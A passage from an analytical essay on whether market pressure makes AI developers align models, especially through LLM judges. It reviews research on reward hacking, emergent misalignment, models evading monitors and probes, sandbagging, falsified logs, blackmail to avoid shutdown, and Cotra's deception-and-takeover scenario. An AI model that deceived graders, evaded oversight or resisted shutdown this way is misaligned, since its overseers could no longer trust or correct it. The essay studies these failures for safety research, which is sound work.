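InstructGPT provides some evidence for the first two. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team and later moved to Anthropic, discussed it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). An alignment tax is any loss of performance, added development expense or delay that results from aligning a system. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's development cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3's. The first version took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a good model in three by reusing data and code. Most customers preferred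 the result to an unaligned model of similar size, so the performance tax was negative for most uses.

Better judges are also used only in training, so they don't raise the cost of serving customers, which is the cost that matters most to a business. Leike thought a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and a safety method that makes a model write two responses to every request and keep the better one doubles the computing cost. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-4o-mini to grade the 76,800 responses in a modest training run costs about $991 more, or about a hundredth of a cent per request when spread over ten million customer requests.

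Leike did not conclude that the market would be enough. In the same essay, he wrote that companies in a highly competitive market can't take on significant alignment taxes unless everyone has to meet the same standards. He also expected existing techniques to fail once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. He based his optimism on other grounds, which he listed in a December 2022 post that Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces. He argued, for example, that developers only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than people can, and that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He repeated the second point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying it holds for many tasks, "including alignment research".

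By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes tests in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge grades the transcript. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) did better than Sonnet 4.5 (September), which did much better than the models released in May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but Anthropic reduced this kind of behavior to almost zero by adding some training data aimed at it.

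These results fit the commercial argument, but they don't show that commercial pressure caused the improvement, because the companies also employ alignment teams. Leike also says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models write. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the tasks of this kind that Anthropic has labels for. That would fit J1's small gain on human preferences.

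Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Part of their case is that a developer can adjust every connection inside a model, which nobody can do to a person. If a model secretly plans to kill its user, they write, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) "will notice this and make it less likely", because the plan takes up circuitry that training could reuse to improve performance.

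If they are right, alignment gets a better judge, and training for performance also removes hidden aims. However, gradient descent responds to a plan only through its effect on the training objective. Training therefore creates almost no pressure to remove a plan that barely lowers performance, and it reinforces a plan that helps the policy earn high scores. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, which quotes the passage, objects that training may produce a model that pursues something only correlated with the intended target.

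In another reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that an easy technical solution doesn't help if people don't use it. Whether this is a problem for judges depends on whether companies would pay to fix the flaws that matter for alignment.

### A flaw that users noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

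OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and also changed the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. For example, an honest reply might score 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

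| Weight of main signal / user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% / 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither source of rewards has become less accurate, but training now favors the flattering reply.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

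OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got it back first. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when its metrics looked good.

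The quick reversal and the lasting changes to OpenAI's process support the commercial argument. But the flawed model had done well on commercial signals before release, and OpenAI set aside the opinions of the only people who gave a warning. The correction also depended on how visible the flaw was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints if only one user in 100,000 had noticed the flaw and complained, but it would have received none about a flaw that users couldn't see.

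### Average errors and selected errors

If 5% of a policy's replies are dangerous and the judge that screens its replies misses 1% of the dangerous ones, a customer who asks one question has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a dangerous reply. That would be good enough for many products.

In training, the policy makes many attempts, and the update reinforces the ones the judge accepts. If the judge accepts each flawed response with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, then

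chance that at least one of n flawed responses passes = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A developer could require three judges to accept a response before it earns a reward. The table gives the results for 8 responses, a typical GRPO group size, and for 256, the number the policy generates in one step of a modest training run.

| Judges | Chance that a given flawed response passes | At least one of 8 passes | At least one of 256 passes |
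|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 7.7% | 92% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.03% |
| Three with shared errors | 0.25% | 2.0% | 47% |

In the last row, each additional judge has a 50% chance of repeating the first one's mistake, so all three accept a flawed response 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25% of the time. The 50% is only an illustration, but models do make similar mistakes, so adding judges from other developers helps much less than it does in the middle row.

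The calculation can exaggerate the danger to training, though. If the judge's errors are random, a flawed strategy earns a reward once in a hundred attempts, and training will favor any honest strategy that succeeds more often. A blind spot is much worse. For example, if the judge always accepts 1% of possible tricks and always rejects the rest, a policy that tries 256 unrelated tricks has the same 92% chance of finding one that works, and it can then earn the full reward with that trick on every prompt.

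A developer can tell random errors from blind spots by having the judge grade the same flawed response many times, with small changes in wording. The judges in the earlier experiments clearly had blind spots, such as lone punctuation marks and invented requirements. Random errors still matter when one wrong acceptance can do harm, such as when a judge decides whether an agent may run a command that deletes a database.

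The commercial incentive to fix selected errors weakens when the selected response looks good to customers as well as to the judge.

### Failures that customers don't see

Commercial pressure pushes developers to fix a failure only if somebody notices it and traces it back to the model. Suppose the dizzy patient is satisfied with a reassuring reply that leaves out the warning signs. If she faints a month later, she may never connect the fainting with the advice, and the developer may never hear about it.

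Large customers can check a model's output better than the patient can. A hospital can have doctors audit a sample of replies, and a bank can test code before running it. Developers can also look for problems that customers would miss, as Anthropic does with its automated audits. But a language-model judge grades the transcripts in those audits, so a policy that can fool judges might fool that one too.

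Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that correcting visible failures could make this problem worse. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks. People judge much of Alex's work, and some rewards come from programs or other models. Her argument runs as follows:

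1. The graders make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks Alex can earn more by deceiving them than by being honest. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes around the sun.
2. Alex understands how its training works and what its graders believe, because it needs this knowledge to do advanced research. It can therefore recognize such opportunities.
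3. Training favors the strategy with the highest reward, which is to look as good as possible to the graders and deceive them where that pays. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. Magma penalizes the deception that it catches. Alex learns to avoid the kinds of deception that Magma can catch.
5. Magma eventually puts many copies of Alex to work on research that people can't follow. If these copies can take control before anyone can correct them, doing so may earn them more reward or serve whatever other aims they have.

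A simple calculation illustrates the fourth step. Let honesty earn 0 extra points, successful deception earn a gain and detected deception cost a penalty. If the policy estimates its chance of being caught as p, deception pays when

p < gain / (gain + penalty)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, deception raises expected reward whenever p, the probability of being caught, is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. The policy then deceives less often, but the remaining deceptions are the ones least likely to be caught.

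Cotra expects the usual methods to work well enough to sell the product. Better graders, more varied training data and tests designed to provoke bad behavior should stop a model from insulting users or deleting a customer's code. But she argues that each method changes how Alex, her hypothetical model, gets the highest reward without making honesty the best strategy in every situation. For example, Alex gains by learning which mistakes careful graders still make and by learning to recognize artificial tests.

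Her conclusion depends on assumptions that she doesn't necessarily expect to hold, such as Magma taking only basic precautions against a takeover. She presents the scenario as a reason to take stronger precautions, and says she isn't confident even in this limited claim.

One reply to Cotra is that retraining deceptive models may make them honest. Suppose 100 training runs would produce 90 honest policies, 8 careless deceivers and 2 that deceive only when they are unlikely to be caught. The developer notices the 8 careless ones and retrains them. That leaves 2 deceptive policies if all 8 become honest, but 6 if half of them only learn to be cautious. The developer's tests find no deception in either case, so the developer can't tell from a clean record which one happened.

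Leike offers some evidence about what the policy was responding to. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. The model then became less aware of tests and less misaligned. If Opus 4.5 had behaved well mainly because it recognized the tests, it should have behaved worse after this change. The result counts against Cotra's fourth step for one current model, although it comes from the model's own developer and relies on an estimate of how aware the model was.

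Others reply that training may produce honest models because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy, even if deception would earn slightly more reward. Cotra considers it risky to bet that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would miss such an obvious way to increase reward. In the appendices to her essay, she says that this bet amounts to claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortcomings many times before relying on one.

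One known shortcoming of this kind is that training can't reinforce a trick the policy never tries, as Lyu and colleagues' runs without seeding illustrated. This protects a developer from tricks that a policy could find only by chance, but it protects less against Alex, which could work out what its graders overlook and try it deliberately.

### Errors by chance and errors on purpose

By Lyu and colleagues' measure, exposure in the earlier example was 3.1 rewarded responses per step when the policy answered with a punctuation mark 2% of the time. If the policy has information about the flaw, it can answer this way every time, and exposure rises fifty-fold to 154, although the judge's false-positive rate hasn't changed.

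Similarly, a developer can make a good product by fixing the flaws that its policies tend to find, starting with those that have the highest exposure. But if a policy searches for flaws, a low-exposure flaw is safe only until the policy finds it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related distinction, first discussing how people could evaluate the work of AI systems that aren't actively working against them, and treating systems that are as a separate case.

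Businesses do pay for protection against deliberate attacks, such as bank fraud and spam written to get past filters. AI companies already face jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A judge hardened against hostile text from users may also resist hostile text from a policy. This is probably the best commercial reason to expect robustness against deliberate deception, although a policy under training can make far more attempts than most human attackers.

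Belrose and Pope argue that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI is hard to control, since a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control a model (quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*). This is a fair point about the policy, but the judge is also a language model, and it reads text that the policy writes. If the right text can control a model, the policy may be able to control its judge.

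In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike proposes avoiding the hardest version of this problem, which is building a judge that can supervise a superhuman policy. He would instead build a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. People could still check its work, and it could then help align more capable systems.

Critics doubt that people could check a model's alignment research well enough. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, objects that a model trained to produce research that convinces reviewers will also learn to produce research that fools them. Another commenter replies that nobody knows how serious this problem would be for alignment research. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies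 of one model may all make the same mistake. The last row of the earlier table applies to models that do research as well as to models that judge.

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch random mistakes but could miss an error that every copy shares. Replication would work better if the findings made testable predictions, since the result of an experiment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

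### Mistakes that a rollback can't fix

OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, although it couldn't take back the advice people had already received. Most product failures, like this one, do limited harm, and the developer learns from them and makes the next model better. A company can make a good product with a process that fails fairly often, as long as it corrects its mistakes quickly.

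The same process is a poor way to prevent a failure that nobody can reverse. Suppose a developer tests a policy a million times and sees no dangerous action. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous actions is below about three in a million. At that rate, 500 million uses could include 1,500 dangerous actions. The product is extremely reliable if each one only causes a bad reply, but the test provides almost no reassurance if a single one is enough to let the policy copy itself beyond the developer's control. The assumption that the tests resemble real use also fails if the policy can recognize tests.

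Optimists answer that irreversible failures are unlikely to come without warning. Models improve in steps, developers can release each one to a limited group first, and a trusted older model can monitor a slightly more capable new one. Earlier, smaller failures would show which protections are weak. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned", so there is some room to learn from such failures now.

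Cotra would reply that responding to warnings can remove the warnings without removing the danger. If Alex made a clumsy attempt to escape control, Magma could penalize it and see fewer attempts afterwards, either because Alex no longer wanted to escape or because it was waiting for a better chance. She also expects people to disagree about what a decline in failures means. It would reassure those who think the training works, but those who suspect that the models are learning to pass tests would expect the same decline.

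The commercial incentive is also weakest for irreversible failures because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A repair that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to the world, but only $10 million to a $100 billion company that the disaster would destroy. If the repair costs $50 million, the company has no commercial reason to pay for it, although the world would gain twenty times its cost.

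Companies may also make the repair because their staff care about the outcome, or because liability laws or mandatory standards make them pay for harm to others or prevent competitors from saving money by skipping it. How much extra effort they make may matter a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the gap between what the market will pay for and what people could do is a large part of the problem.

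### Debate as a way to judge a deceptive policy

Some proposed ways of judging assume from the start that a policy may try to deceive. In debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two models argue in front of a judge:

1. Each model gives an answer to the same question, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it.
2. The models take turns pointing out errors in each other's arguments and responding to criticism.
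3. The judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the winner.
4. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1, and both train on the result.

One model might tell the dizzy patient to stop her tablets at once, and a judge with little medical knowledge could accept that. The other model can then point out that stopping some blood-pressure drugs suddenly can make blood pressure rise sharply, and ask which drug she takes. The judge then only has to follow one specific objection instead of finding the danger alone. The critic in *RLAC* had a similar role, but an outside validator decided whether its criticism was right. In a debate, the judge has to decide that from the arguments.

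The method depends on an assumption that *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* states clearly: a model must find it easier to refute an opponent's lie than to mislead the judge. If r is the chance that the opponent exposes a lie and the judge recognizes this, and the liar wins otherwise, then

expected reward for lying = (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

Lying has a negative expected reward when r is above 50%. If the opponent finds the lie 90% of the time and the judge understands the objection in 80% of those cases, r is 72% and the expected reward is −0.44. An ordinary judge has to find the lie without help, so a small or poorly informed one may do much worse.

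A liar can lower r by making the error hard to locate, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, an argument for a false conclusion might have 100 steps that each look plausible. The opponent knows that the conclusion is probably wrong but can't tell which step fails. If the judge has time to examine only one step and the opponent has to guess which, there is a 1% chance that the judge examines the flawed one. Even if the judge always recognizes the error in that step, lying has an expected reward of +0.98.

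The judge could instead reject every long argument that the two sides can't fully check. This would stop the liar, but it would also punish honest models whenever the truth requires a long argument, as it often does in advanced research. A model would then be safer giving the answer that is easiest to defend. So debate helps most where a clever opponent can reduce a disagreement to one point that the judge can settle.

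*Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* also raises the possibility that people could not judge a debate between two very powerful models. Two copies of a misaligned policy might also decline to expose each other. Each copy is rewarded for winning, but it could accept a loss if it cares more about an aim they share. Cotra treated debate as one of several methods that might let supervision keep up with a model's abilities, but wrote in 2022 that there was no strong evidence that this was feasible.

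DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have described other ways of grading non-verifiable tasks, but developers disclose too little about their training to establish whether any of them also uses debate in production. One reason for a developer to hesitate is that a debate with two speeches from each side and a verdict takes five model calls, while a pointwise judge needs one. A developer mainly trying to improve a product would have to believe that the extra calls catch flaws its customers care about.

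## What happens when the policy is capable or reasons about its grader?

Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario, understands its graders, looks for their mistakes and hides its deception from them. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities one at a time, in models much weaker than Alex. Many of the experiments use rule-based checkers instead of judges, because a program can show exactly when a policy has cheated.

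### From one hack to other misbehavior

A policy that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that had loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehavior emergent misalignment. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reported a similar spread in models that had learned from examples of hacking on harmless tasks.

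In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 training steps, the policies that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then put these policies in unrelated situations. In one, a trading assistant could gain influence by inventing evidence that a human colleague had broken the rules. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that would detect misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the results into one score, where higher is worse.

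| Training | Cheated on the tests? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes, no countermeasure | Yes | Rose, with scores from 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loopholes, with instructions that permit cheating | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Loopholes patched | No | No comparable rise |
| Documents that approve of hacking, then loopholes | Yes, and sooner | Highest, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 |

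The second row shows inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that its only goal is to pass the tests and that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means defying its developer, so there is less misbehavior to generalize.

Customers gain nothing from inoculation prompting by itself, because the trained model still cheats. A developer who cares only about the product would patch the loopholes, and in this experiment that also prevented the wider misalignment. The result supports the argument that commercial incentives can lead developers to prevent misalignment, but only for loopholes they can find. Inoculation prompting is more useful for the remaining loopholes, and a developer would have to care about alignment to use it.

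The last row shows that interviewing a model can be a misleading way to check such a repair. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards it spoke well of hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own hacked programs. A developer who had only interviewed it would have expected it to be less misaligned than the ordinary policies after learning to cheat, but it was more misaligned. All four of its runs scored higher for misalignment than any of the five ordinary runs, which would have a 1 in 126 chance of happening if the training had no effect.

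Inoculation prompting doesn't always work either. An earlier replication with other open models found no measurable benefit, and Anthropic reports that training for more passes over the data sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a particular cue appears.

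Learning to hack some tasks also doesn't always lead a model to hack others or become more widely misaligned. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed similar ability, each finding about 35% of the exploits when the instructions asked for them. Without such instructions, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. In another experiment, two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, learned many different programming hacks and used some on new tasks, but showed almost no wider misalignment.

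The results may disagree because the experiments differed in the models, the variety of hacks or the text about hacking that the models had previously been trained on. In all these experiments, the policy mostly exploited programs rather than language-model judges, so they don't show whether fooling a judge has the same effect.

### Adding a detector to the reward

A developer can subtract points from a policy whenever a monitor catches it cheating. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), with a monitor that read the policy's chain of thought. The policy could continue cheating and learn from the penalty to hide its intentions.

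*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines when such penalties fail. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors had to judge its response. In the main experiment, the policy could earn full marks for a programming task by replacing the function that ran the tests.

Their reward shows why an accurate monitor ought to help. Passing the tests earns 3.0 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag from the monitor costs 3.0. Suppose the policy honestly solves 35% of problems, and a monitor with random errors catches 90% of cheating but also flags 10% of honest attempts:

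expected reward for cheating = 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

expected reward for honesty = 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honesty yields a higher reward than cheating. But if the policy finds a way to cheat that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating yields 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 and becomes the better choice.

Real monitors made errors in patterns that policies could exploit. Wong and colleagues tried a judge, Qwen3 235B, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Most policies still learned to cheat with either one. Simulated monitors that made random errors did as well or better, despite equal or lower accuracy, because the policy had no pattern to exploit.

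The policies got past the probe by first cheating in ways it already missed, then changing their internal activations so that the probe scored the same kind of text as less suspicious. The probe influenced them only through the reward. This makes it less likely that a developer can avoid deception by reading a model's activations instead of its words, at least if the reading affects the reward.

Policies added harmless-looking explanations after the code in 5% of hacked responses without the judge and 29% with it. Labeled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains much of the evasion by itself.

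Testing the judges before training again did little to predict how they would perform during it. Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but policies trained with the most capable one, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with Qwen3 235B. Evasion also carried over to judges that had played no part in training. In three runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three such judges fell by 30% to 34%.

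Better designs worked on two other tasks. In a medical chat where patients suggested a diagnosis, the policy earned a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. The other task rewarded biographies for detail, which encouraged the policy to invent facts. Wong and colleagues used a stronger judge, made it flag more responses and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. Compared with training without a monitor, these changes reduced agreement with wrong patients by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. They also reduced hacking in biographies by 86.2 points, whereas a simple judge penalty had not reduced it.

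Hard problems led to more hacking, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. In the programming task, every unmonitored run on hard problems led to cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set.

A monitor can therefore help during training, and a developer has a commercial reason to pay for one that stops a medical model from agreeing with patients who are wrong. But these conditions were favorable, because the policy was far smaller than its judges and each task had a loophole that the researchers knew about and could measure. They also warn that none of their methods fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

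### Why OpenAI keeps reasoning away from graders

A judge could catch more tricks if it read the policy's chain of thought as well as its response. Suppose the policy reasons that mentioning clinical guidelines will impress the judge, and then adds a sentence about them to its advice to stop the tablets at once. A judge that reads this reasoning can refuse to raise the score for that sentence. GRPO will then favor responses whose reasoning doesn't mention the plan to impress the judge, whether or not the policy still follows it.

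For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought (CoT). It uses them to look for misalignment during training and after release, and *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' limited control over their reasoning as a reassuring weakness. The company combines this monitoring with safety training, behavioral tests and reviews of code that agents write.

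OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought, but its graders accidentally scored them in some of the training for recent models. The company investigated and presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. OpenAI kept its policy and said it was improving its processes to prevent further accidents.

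Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge leaves the judge with less evidence. Suppose 100 responses contain a trick, and the judge would catch 90 of them with the reasoning but only 60 from the responses alone. Hiding the reasoning then raises the number of rewarded tricks from 10 to 40. The developer may have to pay for a stronger judge, more outside checks or more human audits to make up the difference.

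In return, the developer keeps a source of evidence that training has put less pressure on. This trade is hard to justify by product quality alone, because grading the reasoning could improve rewards immediately, while the loss of honest reasoning might not matter to customers until a serious, unexpected failure. But developers also use a model's reasoning to find ordinary faults, so keeping it readable has some commercial value.

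Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that penalties based only on a model's output can make its reasoning less informative. One plausible explanation is that the same model writes both, so a habit it learns in its responses can carry over to its reasoning.

### When the overseer is weaker

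Human graders also have trouble with persuasive mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are now old and small. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

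For questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they based the reward on two easy unit tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
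|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

People approved of more answers after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The question-answering model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people usually tried.

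The time limit explains much of the result. Few people can carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the judges were already wrong more than 40% of the time on a choice between two answers. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit an overseer who lacks the time to check its work, but not that a small model can fool a careful expert. A capable policy could leave experts short of time too, by producing work that takes weeks to verify.

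Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified flaws planted in another model. It did no better than chance at finding these models' misleading answers. This is a reason to be careful with detectors that have only passed tests on planted deception.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

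The researchers measured a model's general ability separately from its rating in a game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability, then estimated the overseer's success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading both arguments | 51.7% |
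| Mafia | Villagers discuss and vote to find a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate has the highest rate, but it provides almost no useful oversight at this gap, because a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, judges generally improved as their overall ability increased, while the debaters' success hardly changed. Improving the judge could therefore more than offset the effect of a stronger debater.

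The estimates also assume that the developer uses the best number of steps. Instead of overseeing the strongest system directly, a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. One step gives an even chance. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead each time and wins each game with a probability of 76%, but it has to win both:

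0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58

Three steps raise the chance of success in each game to 82% but lower the overall chance to 56%. Each extra step makes the individual comparisons easier but adds another opportunity to fail. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single step may be best.

The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each new generation of systems had a 10% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding any such failure through seven generations would be 48%.

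These numbers don't predict how real judges would perform, because the models were told to deceive and the wargame measured whether another model found an imaginary escape convincing. In the programming game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder for overseers to spot. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% estimate appears to depend on extending the trend to stronger attackers. The study provides better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task than for any particular success rate.

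### Policies that reason about the score

The policies in Wong and colleagues' experiments got past their monitors by trial and error. Reasoning models can also think about who might be grading them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how this reasoning increased during the training of o3. The researchers worked with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, to examine versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

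Metagaming is reasoning about rewards or oversight that the task itself doesn't mention. For example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted a program. In one set of alignment tests, the share of responses in which it recognized that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a period of training that included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, which also occurred where reasoning length stayed about the same.

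Later training had mixed effects. The next table compares a late version from this period with the o3 OpenAI released. In the first test, o3 learns that a high score will lead to restrictions on its abilities, and the misaligned action is to answer badly on purpose. In the second, it's under pressure to falsify a log.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
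| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row came from o3 learning to act for better reasons or from o3 no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming is not misalignment in itself. The researchers found no sign of the villainous character that some experiments on emergent misalignment produce, and successful reward hacking was very rare during this part of training. In samples of real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

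What a model writes about its grader may not match what it does, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured behavior instead. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The measure is

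grader gap = share using a style when graders reward it − share using it when graders reward the opposite

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored its grader and negative for one that followed the leaders' wishes.

The gap tended to grow over the course of o3's training on capabilities, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which o3 had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described graders as rewarding honesty or success. An early version was much less affected.

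This is close to Cotra's concern that a policy will behave well only where it expects good behavior to earn a reward. It differs from her scenario because the researchers gave o3 its beliefs about graders and used versions that had received no safety training. Jose and Stastny's results also call for caution about beliefs from synthetic documents. However, Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They also tested the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker, which had shown almost no wider misalignment. Its average gap on one style was 86 points, up from 33 before it learned to hack, so a policy can be highly sensitive to its grader without behaving badly in general.

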